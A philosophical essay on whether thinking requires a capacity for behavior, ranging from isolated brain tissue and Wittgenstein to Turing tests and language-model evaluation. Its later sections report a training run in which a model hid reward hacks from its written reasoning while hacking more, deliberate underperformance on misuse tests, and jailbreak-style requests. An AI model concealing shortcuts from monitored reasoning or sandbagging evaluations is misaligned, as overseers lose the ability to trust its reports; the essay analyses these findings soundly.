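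Experiments haven't settled which theory is right. The Allen Institute's *Landmark experiment sheds new light on the origins of consciousness* reports a direct test of integrated information theory against workspace theory in which neither did well. For example, the sustained connections that integrated information theory predicts at the back of the brain did not appear clearly enough. Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that tests of this sort can't succeed, because they rely on reports, which are output, and integrated information theory implies that two systems could give identical reports although only one was conscious. A defender can answer that reports are still good evidence in human beings, whose brains are built alike, but that doesn't help with an organoid, which can't report anything.

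### From awareness to thought

Even conclusive evidence of awareness in isolated tissue wouldn't show that the tissue was thinking. It might experience only a dull ache or an impression of light. Bayne and colleagues write that we might learn that there is something it is like to be a disconnected brain without learning what it is like. The Allen Institute describes intelligence as doing and consciousness as being. Working out a sum, even silently, is a kind of doing, and neither Φ nor PCI measures whether a system does anything of that kind.

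To show that an island had a thought, researchers would need evidence of what the thought was about. They can decode some of what people dream, but they build their decoders by matching brain activity to what people see or report. Bayne and colleagues doubt that the same patterns would mean the same thing in an unusual brain. Putnam's decoder for X-worlders had a similar difficulty, although X-worlders do talk about things other than pain.

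An isolated hemisphere is a much better candidate for thought than an organoid, because it once received signals from eyes, ears and hands. One of Bauer's patients had the operation at 49. Her isolated hemisphere had been damaged since birth, but it may have stored decades of memories. An organoid that has spent its life in a dish has encountered almost nothing, so it is hard to say what it could think about.

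Smell might provide a way to look for memories in an isolated hemisphere. In some patients the hemisphere still receives signals from the olfactory bulb, and Colombo and colleagues suggest testing whether it distinguishes familiar odors from unfamiliar ones. Having an input means it wouldn't strictly be an island of awareness, but that doesn't matter for the capacity claim, which concerns only output. If the hemisphere responded differently to the smell of the patient's home than to unfamiliar smells, that would be evidence that it recognized something it could never act on, though the recognition might be automatic and not amount to a thought about home.

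## Arguments that thought must be able to show itself

A philosopher who holds that thought must be able to show itself in behavior will deny that an isolated hemisphere recognizes anything, even if it responds in a special way to the smell of home. That denial needs an argument. Philosophers have based such arguments on how people learn words for thoughts, what an ideal observer could find out, what gives a thought its content, and the body's role in perception.

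### Outward criteria

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in his *Philosophical Investigations* that "An 'inner process' stands in need of outward criteria." Severin Schroeder (2018), in *Wittgenstein and His Legacy*, explains that something is a criterion if the meaning of a word makes it good evidence for applying that word, even though it can mislead. A symptom is something people learn from experience to be evidence. Crying out is a criterion of pain, whereas a faster pulse is at most a symptom.

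The argument begins with what it takes to understand that someone else is in pain. Suppose a woman learned the word "pain" only by attending to her own pains. She could tell a pain in her foot from a pain in her hand. But she wouldn't feel the pain of the man across the room, and she couldn't learn from her own feelings what would make a pain his. She would need some way to connect pains with particular people. Wittgenstein's answer was that the person in pain is the one who expresses it. So nobody could have our concept of pain if pain had no natural expression.

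Thoughts need criteria too, because what passes through a person's mind doesn't determine what the person is thinking. Schroeder describes someone who remembers that he has to thank his aunt for an unwelcome present. He may picture the parcel and recall a phone call, but the same images could accompany the thought that he won't write to her. On this view, he is thinking what he could sincerely say he was thinking, and his thought can also show in what he goes on to do.

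People have many thoughts they never reveal, but this is no objection to Wittgenstein's remark, which doesn't imply that every thought has an outward sign. Schroeder's example is the claim that Queen Victoria remembered her wedding day just before she died. Nobody can check this, yet it is presumably true or false, because we know from many other cases what it is for someone to remember a wedding. Wittgenstein imagined a reader asking whether he was "a behaviourist in disguise". Schroeder replies that Wittgenstein never tried to reduce mental states to behavior or dispositions.

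The Weather Watchers are a harder case, because none of them ever reveals a thought. One might say that they always do what Queen Victoria did once, but Wittgenstein distrusted this move from "sometimes" to "always". People sometimes disobey orders, but he wrote that if nobody ever obeyed one, the concept of an order "would have lost its purpose". He also wrote that we say someone talks to himself only if he can speak in the ordinary sense.

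However, the concept of thought doesn't have to serve any purpose for the Weather Watchers. We are the ones who use it, and we learned it from people who talk. A follower of Wittgenstein could answer that a concept that applies in familiar cases may not apply in all others. Wittgenstein's example was "It is 5 o'clock on the sun", which sounds meaningful until one asks what would make it true. But that sentence fails because the time of day depends on where the sun is in the sky, and the sun isn't in its own sky. To show that "Wendy is thinking about snow" fails in the same way, one would have to show that thinking depends on being able to express it, which is the point in dispute.

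Wittgenstein gave good reasons to believe that some thoughts depend on a setting. Nobody could intend to play chess if the game didn't exist, and he doubted that anyone could feel ardent hope for one second regardless of what came before and after. So Wendy can't hope for checkmate. But she has watched the sky all her life, which gives her hope for snow an ample setting, even though none of it is behavior.

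### What an interpreter could find out

Davidson, who argued that thought requires language, also held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker believes. Dennett held that having beliefs is just being a system whose behavior one can reliably predict by treating it as having them. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds the same idea in both philosophers and criticizes it. Slightly simplified, it is:

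*x believes that p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute to x the belief that p.*

The interpreter is an idealized human who doesn't know at the start what *x* believes. If we add that her only evidence is *x*'s behavior, it follows that nobody can have a belief that their behavior doesn't reveal.

Byrne's main objection is an example of a belief that never shows in behavior. You are walking alone in a forest, thinking about philosophy, and you notice a rabbit in the grass. You give no sign of having seen it, and by the end of the walk you have forgotten it. You certainly believed for a moment that there was a rabbit ahead, but an interpreter who knew everything you ever did would have no reason to think so.

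The natural repair is to tell the interpreter what you would have done, for example that you would have mentioned the rabbit if you had met a rabbit hunter a minute later. This turns the view into a version of the capacity claim. But Byrne points out that people interpreting each other in everyday life don't know a vast amount about what others would have done, and neither does an anthropologist visiting a strange tribe. If the reason for believing in the ideal interpreter was that she is a better version of these people, the repair removes that reason.

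He also describes what amounts to a finkish belief. A man with very sharp senses believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is observing him. He would notice any interpreter who came to watch him, and so lose the belief she was trying to discover. This is a problem for Dennett's interpreter, who has to observe her subject, though Davidson's could perhaps work from a written description.

Byrne doubts that looking inside the head, instead of at behavior, would guarantee that an interpreter could discover what someone believes. Even if a light bulb marked "rabbit" lit up in your brain, it wouldn't be certain in advance that an interpreter could work out from it exactly what you believed. And if there were a rule for translating bulbs into beliefs, the rule would be enough without the interpreter.

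For the question about behavior, though, it is enough that the interpreter may use the brain as evidence. Byrne allows that inner facts might count against a belief, as when a convincing human body turns out to be a hollow shell controlled from Mars. If so, it is hard to see why they can't count in favor of one. An interpreter who studied Wendy's brain might find a state that arises when certain clouds gather, leads to another state that usually comes with falling snow, and brings pleasure. Davidson's interpreter starts in much the same way when she notices that a stranger says "es regnet" whenever it rains.

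Davidson concentrated on behavior because people learn what words mean by observing speakers, so he thought observable behavior must determine what words mean. Byrne answers that we constantly learn about things that our evidence doesn't determine. We learn about dinosaurs from fossils, for example, though fossils don't settle every fact about dinosaurs. He adds that even if people must be able to learn each language by watching some speaker of it, they needn't be able to learn it by watching every speaker. A completely paralyzed German could thus go on thinking in German, because people could still learn the language from Germans who talk.

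### What gives a thought its content

An interpreter of Wendy's brain would soon have to choose between rival interpretations. A third argument is that there may be no right choice unless Wendy can act.

Suppose a state of her brain, S, occurs whenever pale flakes drift past her. The flakes are usually snow, but sometimes they are volcanic ash that looks exactly the same. S could mean *it is snowing* or *pale flakes are falling*. Its causes don't settle which, since both snow and ash produce it. Papineau (1993) makes the same point in *Philosophical Naturalism* about the belief that there is an ice cream in front of you. A plastic ice cream or a hologram can also cause that belief, but the belief isn't that an ice cream, a plastic one or a hologram is in front of you.

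Suppose two creatures who can move, Dora and Clara, also have S. When S occurs, Dora opens her mouth to drink, which works only if the flakes are snow. Clara closes her eyes to keep the flakes out, which works just as well if they are ash. Plausibly, S means *it is snowing* in Dora and *pale flakes are falling* in Clara. Wendy does neither, so nothing seems to give S one meaning rather than the other in her. If the same is true of all her states, they aren't about anything in particular, and it is doubtful that she has any thoughts.

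This argument is based on success semantics, a theory that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. On this theory, the condition that makes a belief true is the one that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds a related view, that a representation's meaning depends on its consumers, the systems that use it.

The theory doesn't require every belief to guide action. People have beliefs about the distant past that will never affect what they do, and someone could even believe that there are no agents. Papineau answers that beliefs are made up of concepts. The concept of an agent gets its content from beliefs that can guide action, and people can then combine it with other concepts in beliefs that can't. This explains how a person can have idle thoughts, but not how Wendy could, because none of her concepts has ever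 guided an action.

Perhaps S has consumers inside Wendy. When S occurs, she expects the ground to be wet after the next thaw. If the flakes were ash, the ground stays dry and she is surprised, and from then on she expects wet ground only if the air was also cold. Her expectations succeed only when the flakes are snow, so they seem to do for Wendy what drinking does for Dora. A defender of the argument can reply that this only moves the problem, because the expectation might itself mean *the ground will be wet* or *the ground will be dark and shiny*. If inner states get their meanings only from each other, we could reinterpret all of them together, and only behavior would connect them to one set of things in the world.

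But Papineau argues that successful action isn't enough to do this either. Suppose a man walks to a shop. He may want ice cream and believe that the walk will get him some, or he may want exercise and believe that the walk will give him that. On both interpretations, if his belief is true, he gets what he wants. His later behavior may rule out one of these interpretations. But if we systematically reinterpret his beliefs and desires, changing both in the same way, acting on true beliefs will still satisfy his desires. We could tell what S meant from Dora's drinking only because we assumed she wanted water.

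Papineau therefore adds history to his theory, so that a desire is for whatever result led evolution or learning to preserve it. He imagines a woman who keeps wanting to visit a certain spot in a park but doesn't know whether she goes for the flowers or the restful atmosphere. On his theory, she goes for whichever effect of her earlier visits kept the desire going.

This makes the argument much less favorable to the capacity claim, because having beliefs and desires then depends on past behavior rather than a present capacity for it. If the woman in the park became totally paralyzed, her desire would have the same history and so the same content. Papineau also discusses a being physically identical to you that formed by chance from passing molecules a moment ago. The replica could walk and talk as well as you can, but it has no history of selection, so on this theory it has no beliefs or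 desires.

Most philosophers find it absurd that the replica has no beliefs. Papineau replies that he is offering a scientific account of what beliefs are, not an analysis of what the word "belief" means, and that such accounts can overturn ordinary judgments. This defense is reasonable, but it makes it harder to show that the Weather Watchers make no sense. If content depends on past selection, we would have to discover that, so the story of the Weather Watchers needn't contain any contradiction in terms.

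The theory might even allow for Weather Watchers with a different past. Suppose their distant ancestors walked about looking for snow to drink, and later generations put down roots and lost their nerves and muscles. S could then have inherited its meaning from creatures who acted on it, although no Weather Watcher has moved for a million years. (Evolution would also have to explain why such an expensive brain survived.)

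History inside a single mind might be enough too. Papineau accepts that learning can give a state a purpose, and Wendy's learning could preserve the habits of thought that lead to true predictions. This goes beyond his theory, because he explains the purpose of beliefs by the actions they prompt. Another suggestion, which he traces to Bertrand Russell, is that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. Wendy's longing for snow might end when it snows, without her acting. Papineau objects that eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them, and that some desires fade because people can't satisfy them. These are good objections to the suggestion as a complete theory, but they don't show that only action could give a desire its object.

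The argument from use is the most serious difficulty for the Weather Watchers. It shows that a pattern of activity isn't about snow just because snow causes it. Something more is needed, but it is much less clear that this has to be behavior, because the best-developed version of the theory relies on selection, which can work on things other than behavior.

### Skills of the body

Some philosophers think the arguments so far treat the body too much as a device for carrying out what the mind has already decided. Thompson (2012), in *Sensorimotor subjectivity*, credits Susan Hurley and Alva Noë, among others, with an approach that explains perception through the way sensation and movement affect each other. When you look at a tomato, you see only its front, but you understand how its appearance would change if you walked around it. On Noë's view, this practical understanding is part of seeing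 a whole tomato. Noë (2006), in *Precis of Action in Perception*, describes perception as "skillful activity on the part of the animal as a whole" rather than a process in the brain.

In *Concept Pluralism, Direct Perception, and the Fragility of Presence*, Noë extends the account from perception to thought by proposing that concepts and sensorimotor skills are two kinds of the same thing, which he calls skills of access. If thinking requires concepts, and having a concept is a skill like knowing how to look around a tomato, then a creature with no bodily skills seems to have no concepts to think with. The last step is open to question, since swimming and chess are both skills, but swimming involves the body in a way that chess does not.

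The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has made a more direct objection in several papers, starting with *Understanding the embodiment of perception* (2006). According to a 2007 blog summary of that paper, he distinguishes the claim that exercising sensorimotor skills helps cause perceptual experience from the claim that it is part of what the experience consists in. Aizawa rejects the second claim, and only that claim could support the conceptual necessity of behavior. If exercising the skills only helps cause the experience, something else might cause it instead.

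Aizawa's main evidence is paralysis. In *Consciousness*, Aizawa (2010) cites the curare experiments, in which volunteers kept perceiving while completely paralyzed, and asks how someone with locked-in syndrome could be conscious if consciousness required the brain, body and world to work together. He also notes that Noë had treated paralysis as if it were quadriplegia. People with quadriplegia can usually still move their eyes and head to explore what they see, but the volunteers couldn't. In *Is perceiving bodily action?*, Aizawa (2019) concludes that paralysis strongly challenges the view that perceiving is bodily action, and that the eye-movement research often cited for that view doesn't support it.

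Noë can reply that he never meant that a perceiver has to be moving. In a passage Aizawa quotes, Noë says that experience depends on implicit knowledge of how movement would affect the senses, "whether or not one actually moves". His collaborator Kevin O'Regan compares a perceiver to an explorer, who is still an explorer while asleep in a tent. Aizawa finds two views in Noë's work, one on which perceivers have to move and a weaker one on which they only have to possess the skills, but he accepts that Noë argues most fully for the weaker one.

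The curare experiments don't refute the weaker view, because people given the drug still knew what happens when they turn their head. But this view doesn't require a capacity for behavior, since a man whose motor nerves have died can still know how the room would look from the door. Probably nobody could learn this without having moved, in which case the view requires movement in the thinker's past. If a creature could be born with the knowledge, the view wouldn't require past movement either.

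*Experiential blindness revisited* (2010) defends Noë in a different way. The title refers to cases in which, according to Noë, people's senses work but they don't have normal perceptual experience because they lack the right skills. Aizawa and a co-author had objected that something was wrong with these people's senses. The paper accepts that the objection exposes limits in Noë's theory, but maintains that perception and action still depend on each other. That may well be true of how human perception develops and normally works, but it isn't enough to show that a person who has lost all movement can't perceive.

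In *Locked-in syndrome*, Kyselo and Di Paolo (2015) agree that paralysis forces defenders of embodiment to say what they mean by the term. They think that views like Noë's either can't explain how locked-in patients think or can explain it only by giving the body a merely historical role. They hold the enactivist view that a living body is a system that maintains itself, and that cognition is its activity of making sense of its surroundings. They take embodiment to consist in forms of agency that remain when the body can't move.

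This is a good answer to the charge that embodied theories imply locked-in patients have no minds. But it succeeds by separating embodiment from movement, so it can't also show that thought requires behavior. It might rule out a mind with no body, and perhaps a mind in an isolated hemisphere, if the hemisphere isn't a living system in its own right. Wendy is alive and responds in thought to the weather. Whether she has the right kind of agency depends on whether she can direct her attention, and Strawson says she can't.

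### Whose behavior the arguments require

The four arguments therefore require behavior from different individuals, and some versions require no behavior. The table applies them to a patient who becomes totally paralyzed and never recovers, and to Wendy as Strawson describes her.

| Argument | Where there must be behavior | New thoughts in the patient? | Thoughts in Wendy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Among the people who have the concept of thought | Yes | Yes |
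| Interpretation, from behavior alone | In each thinker | No | No |
| Interpretation, with access to the brain | Nowhere | Yes | Yes |
| Use, with a history of action | In the thinker's past or its ancestors' | Yes | No, unless her ancestors acted |
| Embodiment as movement | In each thinker, at the time | No | No |
| Embodiment as possession of skills | Usually in the thinker's past | Yes | Only if she was born with the skills |
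| Embodiment as living agency | Nowhere | Yes | Doubtful, because she is passive |

Only two versions require behavior of each thinker. The curare experiments refute the first, which identifies perceiving with movement. The second, which limits the interpreter to evidence from behavior, has a strange consequence for paralyzed patients. Suppose two such patients, with their brains in the same state, are silently trying to remember a song. One recovers and describes what he was thinking, and the other dies without recovering. An interpreter who knew only their behavior would attribute the thought to the first patient but not the second, even though they differed only afterward. She would treat them alike if she were also told what each would have said had he recovered, but then she would be relying on a recovery that one of them never had. A patient whose nerves had died would have needed new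 ones to recover.

The argument from use gives the kind claim some support, because members of a species usually share the history that gives their states content. But the argument depends on that history, not on what the kind can do. Creatures rooted in place but descended from ancestors that walked could therefore have thoughts, even if none of their kind can behave. A chance replica of a human being could behave normally and still have no thoughts, because it lacks that history.

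## What a failed test shows about a machine

None of the arguments for a link between thought and behavior requires a thinker to behave like a human, but tests of machines often do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine plays well if the interrogator is wrong as often as he would be when trying to tell a man from a woman in the same way.

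Turing saw that the imitation game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow, inaccurate arithmetic, even though he can think. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and the interrogator would recognize it as a machine. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that nobody need worry about it if someone can build a machine that plays the game well.

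The answer is good enough for Turing's purpose, because he wanted to know whether a machine could succeed. But it doesn't help with a machine that plays badly, which may still be thinking if his concession is right.

### A flight test that planes fail

*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) makes the same point with a story about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight but give up because their definitions also cover things they don't count as flying: pebbles move through the air, balloons stay up, and penguins have wings and feathers. Inspired by Turing, they decide to certify that something flies only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, however long they watch.

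Bullets and soap bubbles fail this test, as they should, but so do planes, helicopters, bats and hummingbirds, which can all fly. The philosophers accept this because they only want to be certain that whatever passes can fly. They assure inventors that "failing the Test proves nothing".

French thinks a machine that passed Turing's test would certainly be intelligent, but that the test detects only human intelligence. An interrogator could ask both players to rate "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear, or dry leaves as hiding places. People from the same culture give similar ratings because they have had similar experiences, and French thought a machine would need those experiences to answer as they do. He didn't foresee how many such associations a machine could pick up from text. These make the test easier for a machine to pass, but an intelligent being that knew nothing of teddy bears would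 still fail. A decade later, in *Peeking behind the screen*, French called the test too hard and too anthropocentric to be a reasonable test of machine intelligence in general.

### What counts as a program's behavior

A language model, the kind of program behind most chatbots, works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the text. The process then repeats.

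The text that a chatbot prints is clearly behavior, but it is less clear whether the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens are. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function that produces these probabilities, and treat the software that picks tokens as part of the test conditions. On that view, the probabilities are the model's output. If the machine is instead the whole chatbot, they are events inside it, like the activity in a person's motor cortex before the person speaks. Either definition of the machine is defensible, but it has to stay the same throughout an argument. Even if the probabilities count as behavior, a user of the chatbot may never see them.

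Some parts of a model's printed text can be better evidence of its ability than others. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some also run searches or computer code. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines records of models taking tests that have become too easy to separate them by score. In some subjects, a model's reasoning and tool use still contained signs of how capable it was, but its messages didn't.

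A program can also run with no output. Suppose two computers run the same program on the same problem and go through the same steps, but only one has a screen. If the computer with the screen is thinking, it is hard to see why the other isn't, since the screen only displays results the program has already worked out.

The capacity claim can survive this case. Plugging in a screen changes nothing in the program, so the missing screen is like the gag that kept Ruth from shouting. A program with no instructions for displaying anything is a harder case. Someone would have to write new code before it could show its results, just as a patient with ALS would need new nerves before he could move. If the program's calculations amounted to thinking, it would think without any capacity for behavior.

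### How much a failure should change anyone's mind

A sealed program of this kind fails every test, whatever is going on inside it. To see how much a failure shows in other cases, let *p* be the probability, before the test, that a system thinks. Let *s* be the test's sensitivity, the share of thinkers that pass, and let *f* be the share of non-thinkers that pass anyway. Thinkers that fail make up *p*(1 − *s*) of all cases, and non-thinkers that fail make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). So the probability that a system thinks, given that it failed, is:

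*p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]*

The table shows the results for someone who starts out undecided, with *p* = 0.5.

| Sensitivity (*s*) | Non-thinkers that pass (*f*) | Probability of thinking after a failure | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Nothing passes |

If a test is sensitive, meaning that most thinking systems pass it, a failure is strong evidence that the system doesn't think. If the sensitivity is 0.2, only a fifth of thinking systems pass, so a failure is only weak evidence, although a pass is still good evidence that the system thinks. The seagull test is an extreme example, because almost all flying things fail it even though a pass is a reliable sign of flight. When no system can pass, as with sealed programs, a failure is no evidence about whether the system thinks.

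The starting probability matters too. Someone who began at 0.9, perhaps because the system had already done something impressive, would still be at 0.49 after it failed the most sensitive test in the table.

Repeated failures can add up even if each one is weak evidence. Ten failures on tests with a sensitivity of 0.2 would lower the probability that the machine thinks from 0.5 to about 0.15. But this assumes the failures are independent. If one misleading instruction caused all ten, they are little better as evidence than one failure.

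Sensitivity is the hardest number to estimate. Researchers could check brain tests for unresponsive patients on people who could already follow commands, but nobody has a group of machines that everyone agrees can think. The nearest substitute is to give the tests to people. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine tests of AI systems, mostly about social situations, morality and humor. On average, participants agreed with the official answer 69.7 percent of the time, so the average participant would have failed if the pass mark were 80 percent. On one test, they agreed only 45 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. One item on that test was the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer was "unsupportive", but participants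 on average rated the remark fairly supportive.

The official answers are probably at fault here, and problems in arithmetic or logic would be less open to dispute. A test may also miss thinking in machines at a different rate than it does in people. But if many people fail a test, a machine's failure on it is weak evidence that the machine can't think.

### Why a capable model can fail

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. A student who panics in an exam may fail despite knowing the answers, and one who cheats may pass without knowing them. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, doubting that a good result shows competence but readily accepting that a bad one shows its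 absence. Millière and Rathkopf see this as a sign of anthropocentric bias, which means holding machines to human standards without a good reason.

One form of the bias is to overlook a cause of failure that is unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect of such causes in 13 models that are small and old by today's standards. To test whether a model could recognize correct grammar, they compared the probabilities it gave to pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They also asked the model to answer 1 or 2 to say which sentence was more grammatical. The models generally did better when their probabilities were compared, and some did little better than chance when asked. Answering the question requires understanding it and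 connecting each sentence with a number, as well as knowing grammar. Small children similarly use grammar that they couldn't explain.

Hu and Frank also tested models on predicting missing words and on two kinds of reasoning. In three of the four areas, the gap between the easier and harder methods was significantly smaller in larger models. When they tested one model at ten stages of its training, the easier methods revealed its abilities earlier. Failures may therefore be most misleading in weak systems, which have the most trouble with the parts of a test that aren't supposed to matter.

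But an easier test doesn't always reveal a hidden ability. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though many people are tempted to say $3. On problems like this, the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer even when they only had to choose between it and the right one. Choosing from a short list may also let more systems pass by guessing, though using many questions reduces this risk.

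The form in which a model receives a question can also hide what the model can do. Language models became well known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, explain that a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. This is rather like asking someone to count the letters in a word they have only heard. Voudouris and colleagues describe a similar problem with arithmetic, where a common number such as 100 can be a single token but a longer number is split into several. Models did much better when researchers reduced the problem.

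A model may also need more steps. Millière and Rathkopf describe a 2025 experiment with a model that repeatedly revises its internal state before producing a word. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few steps it favored "jars", and after more steps it favored the correct answer, "glow sticks". The extra steps produced no text, so someone who saw only the early answer would have underestimated what the model could do with more of them.

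Sometimes a network fails a test because another process inside it interferes. Researchers trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks first memorized the answers to the training problems and then developed a general method. But the memorized answers interfered with the method, so the networks kept doing badly on new problems until further training removed those answers. Before then, a researcher could find the general method inside a network that was still failing. This is probably the clearest of these cases, because the evidence of competence didn't depend on an improved score.

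The other bias that Millière and Rathkopf discuss is dismissing a success because the machine achieved it in an unusual way. They argue that a model with a general method of addition can add, even if no human adds that way. Turing's concession supports them, because if thinking can differ greatly from what people do, an unfamiliar method isn't enough to show that a machine isn't thinking.

### Trying and succeeding

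If a model can fail at something it is able to do, we need an account of what being able to do it means. Harding and Sharadin offer one that resembles Lewis's analysis of dispositions. Slightly simplified, it is:

*A model is able to do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which, reliably, if its output is best explained as directed at doing X, it succeeds in doing X.*

The background conditions include the wording of the question and the method of picking tokens. Harding and Sharadin use "directed at" where accounts of human abilities use "trying", but they don't assume that models have intentions. They suggest testing whether an answer is directed at a task by changing the question. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 plus 34, and that answer is directed at adding, it should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" becomes "the sum of". If someone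 has told the model to answer 57 whatever the question, the answer is right but isn't directed at adding, so it is no evidence that the model can add.

The account deals well with obstacles outside the model. Suppose a company adds a filter that blocks every offensive sentence before a user sees it. The model and filter together can't insult anyone, but Harding and Sharadin hold that the model keeps the ability and the filter masks it, because the model would succeed without the filter. A model on a computer with no screen keeps its abilities for the same reason.

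Training a model to refuse harmful requests, as developers often do, raises a harder case. A cleverly worded request can sometimes still get an answer, and Harding and Sharadin conclude that such training mostly changes how often a model's output is directed at the harmful task and leaves the ability in place. But they also consider training so effective that no request would ever work. It seems natural to say the model has then lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They mention a possible repair, which is to require that the model could actually do something that would bring about the result.

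The dispute about built-in masks arises here too. Ordinary training is like a motive that a super-spartan could give up, while perfect training is like the blocked child's nervous system. Harding and Sharadin also draw a line like Contessa's. They count a model as a new one once training has changed its internal numbers, so an ability it has after more training isn't necessarily one it had before. But they allow that if a little training brings out an ability, the original model probably had it.

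Some researchers define ability more closely in terms of performance. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern in a model's behavior over groups of similar questions. A single wrong answer is therefore unimportant, but the definition also implies that an ability that never showed under any of the conditions tested would not be a capability. This is reasonable for deciding what to train next, but we can't use it to find out whether a machine could think without showing it, because the definition rules that out from the start.

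### Fewer mentions of shortcuts, but more shortcuts

Training can suppress a sign of something without removing the thing itself, as a recent case shows. Models sometimes earn credit for a task through a shortcut their developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In one small training run at Google, a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of any released model.

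Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the effect. During training, words about hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the beginning of training to 36.4 percent at the end.

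These figures can be read as a drop in sensitivity. Searching the reasoning for mentions of hacks would have caught about 89 percent of them at the beginning but only about 64 percent at the end. As the reasoning mentioned hacks less often, the absence of a mention also became weaker evidence of honest work. If the 26 percent increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the beginning there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

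The penalty was probably responsible. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

The silent hacks are like an X-worlder's pain in that their usual expression has gone. But an X-worlder keeps quiet for a reason, and these figures don't show that the model had one. They also don't show that it was still thinking about hacking without writing it down, since it might have taken a shortcut without considering it, as a driver may take a familiar turn. The hacks were also still visible in the solutions, which is how Google could count them. The case is good evidence that one kind of output can stop reflecting what a system does, but not that a system can think without any capacity for output.

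A model might also fail a test on purpose, as Block's machine would if it thought acting intelligently wasn't in its interest. Google's report has a section on deliberate underperformance in tests of whether the model could help someone misuse it. On Harding and Sharadin's account, such a failure is weak evidence about the model's abilities, because its output isn't directed at succeeding.

### Excuses that fit any failure

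Someone who appeals to a machine's hidden competence can explain away any failure by saying that the question was badly worded, that the machine needed more time, or that it wasn't trying. The same excuses could be made for a rock, which fails every test of arithmetic because it can't do arithmetic. If any failure can be excused, the claim that a machine is competent is as empty as the claim that something has a capacity when unlimited masks are allowed.

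Even sensible excuses for a model's failure can go too far. Millière and Rathkopf discuss puzzles in which a model sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another string in the same way. Some models did well with the normal alphabet but worse when researchers shuffled its order. Critics concluded that the models couldn't really reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models couldn't do reliably without running computer code.

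The reply is plausible, since someone can be good at analogies and bad at counting. But if the model succeeds only with a program that counts for it, perhaps the model and the program together have the ability. In Lewis's example, Willie's big brother would hurt people for him, but that doesn't make Willie himself disposed to hurt people. To defend the model, one would have to show that the program does only the counting and that the model works out the analogy.

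A system can also perform well without the competence it seems to have. One that had only memorized a table of sums would get those sums right and fail on any others. Voudouris and colleagues mention Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the 1900s but was responding to unconscious cues from his owner. They also mention image-recognition programs that do as well as people until someone alters the pictures in ways people can't see.

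Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, raise this objection to Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million decisions by people in psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers see it as a step toward a unified theory of the human mind. Da Pelo and colleagues gave a description of one of the experiments to other language models that lacked the special training, and some of them matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did. They conclude that matching human behavior doesn't show that a system works as the human mind does, and they call the assumption that it does the "ascription fallacy".

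They compare such models to a plane, which flies but doesn't explain how birds fly. The comparison is a strong argument against treating Centaur as a theory of human psychology, but a much weaker argument that machines don't think, because planes do fly, and French's islanders would be wrong to deny it.

Evidence that machines can pass a test without thinking doesn't make failures more informative either. If half of all non-thinkers could pass a test with a sensitivity of 0.9, a failure would lower an undecided person's probability that the machine thinks to 0.17 instead of 0.10. Passing would be much weaker evidence of thinking, and failing would also be slightly weaker evidence against it, because non-thinkers would fail less often. Someone who thinks a test is easy to pass by trickery should therefore be cautious about both results.

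### When failure is evidence of absence

A good excuse for a model's failure lets researchers predict how the model would do without the obstacle. If it adds badly because of how its tokens divide long numbers, it should do better when someone separates the digits. If it needs more steps, it should improve when it gets them. If the model succeeds after the change, the earlier failure was a false negative, but if it does no better, that excuse no longer explains the failure and researchers should be more confident that the ability is missing.

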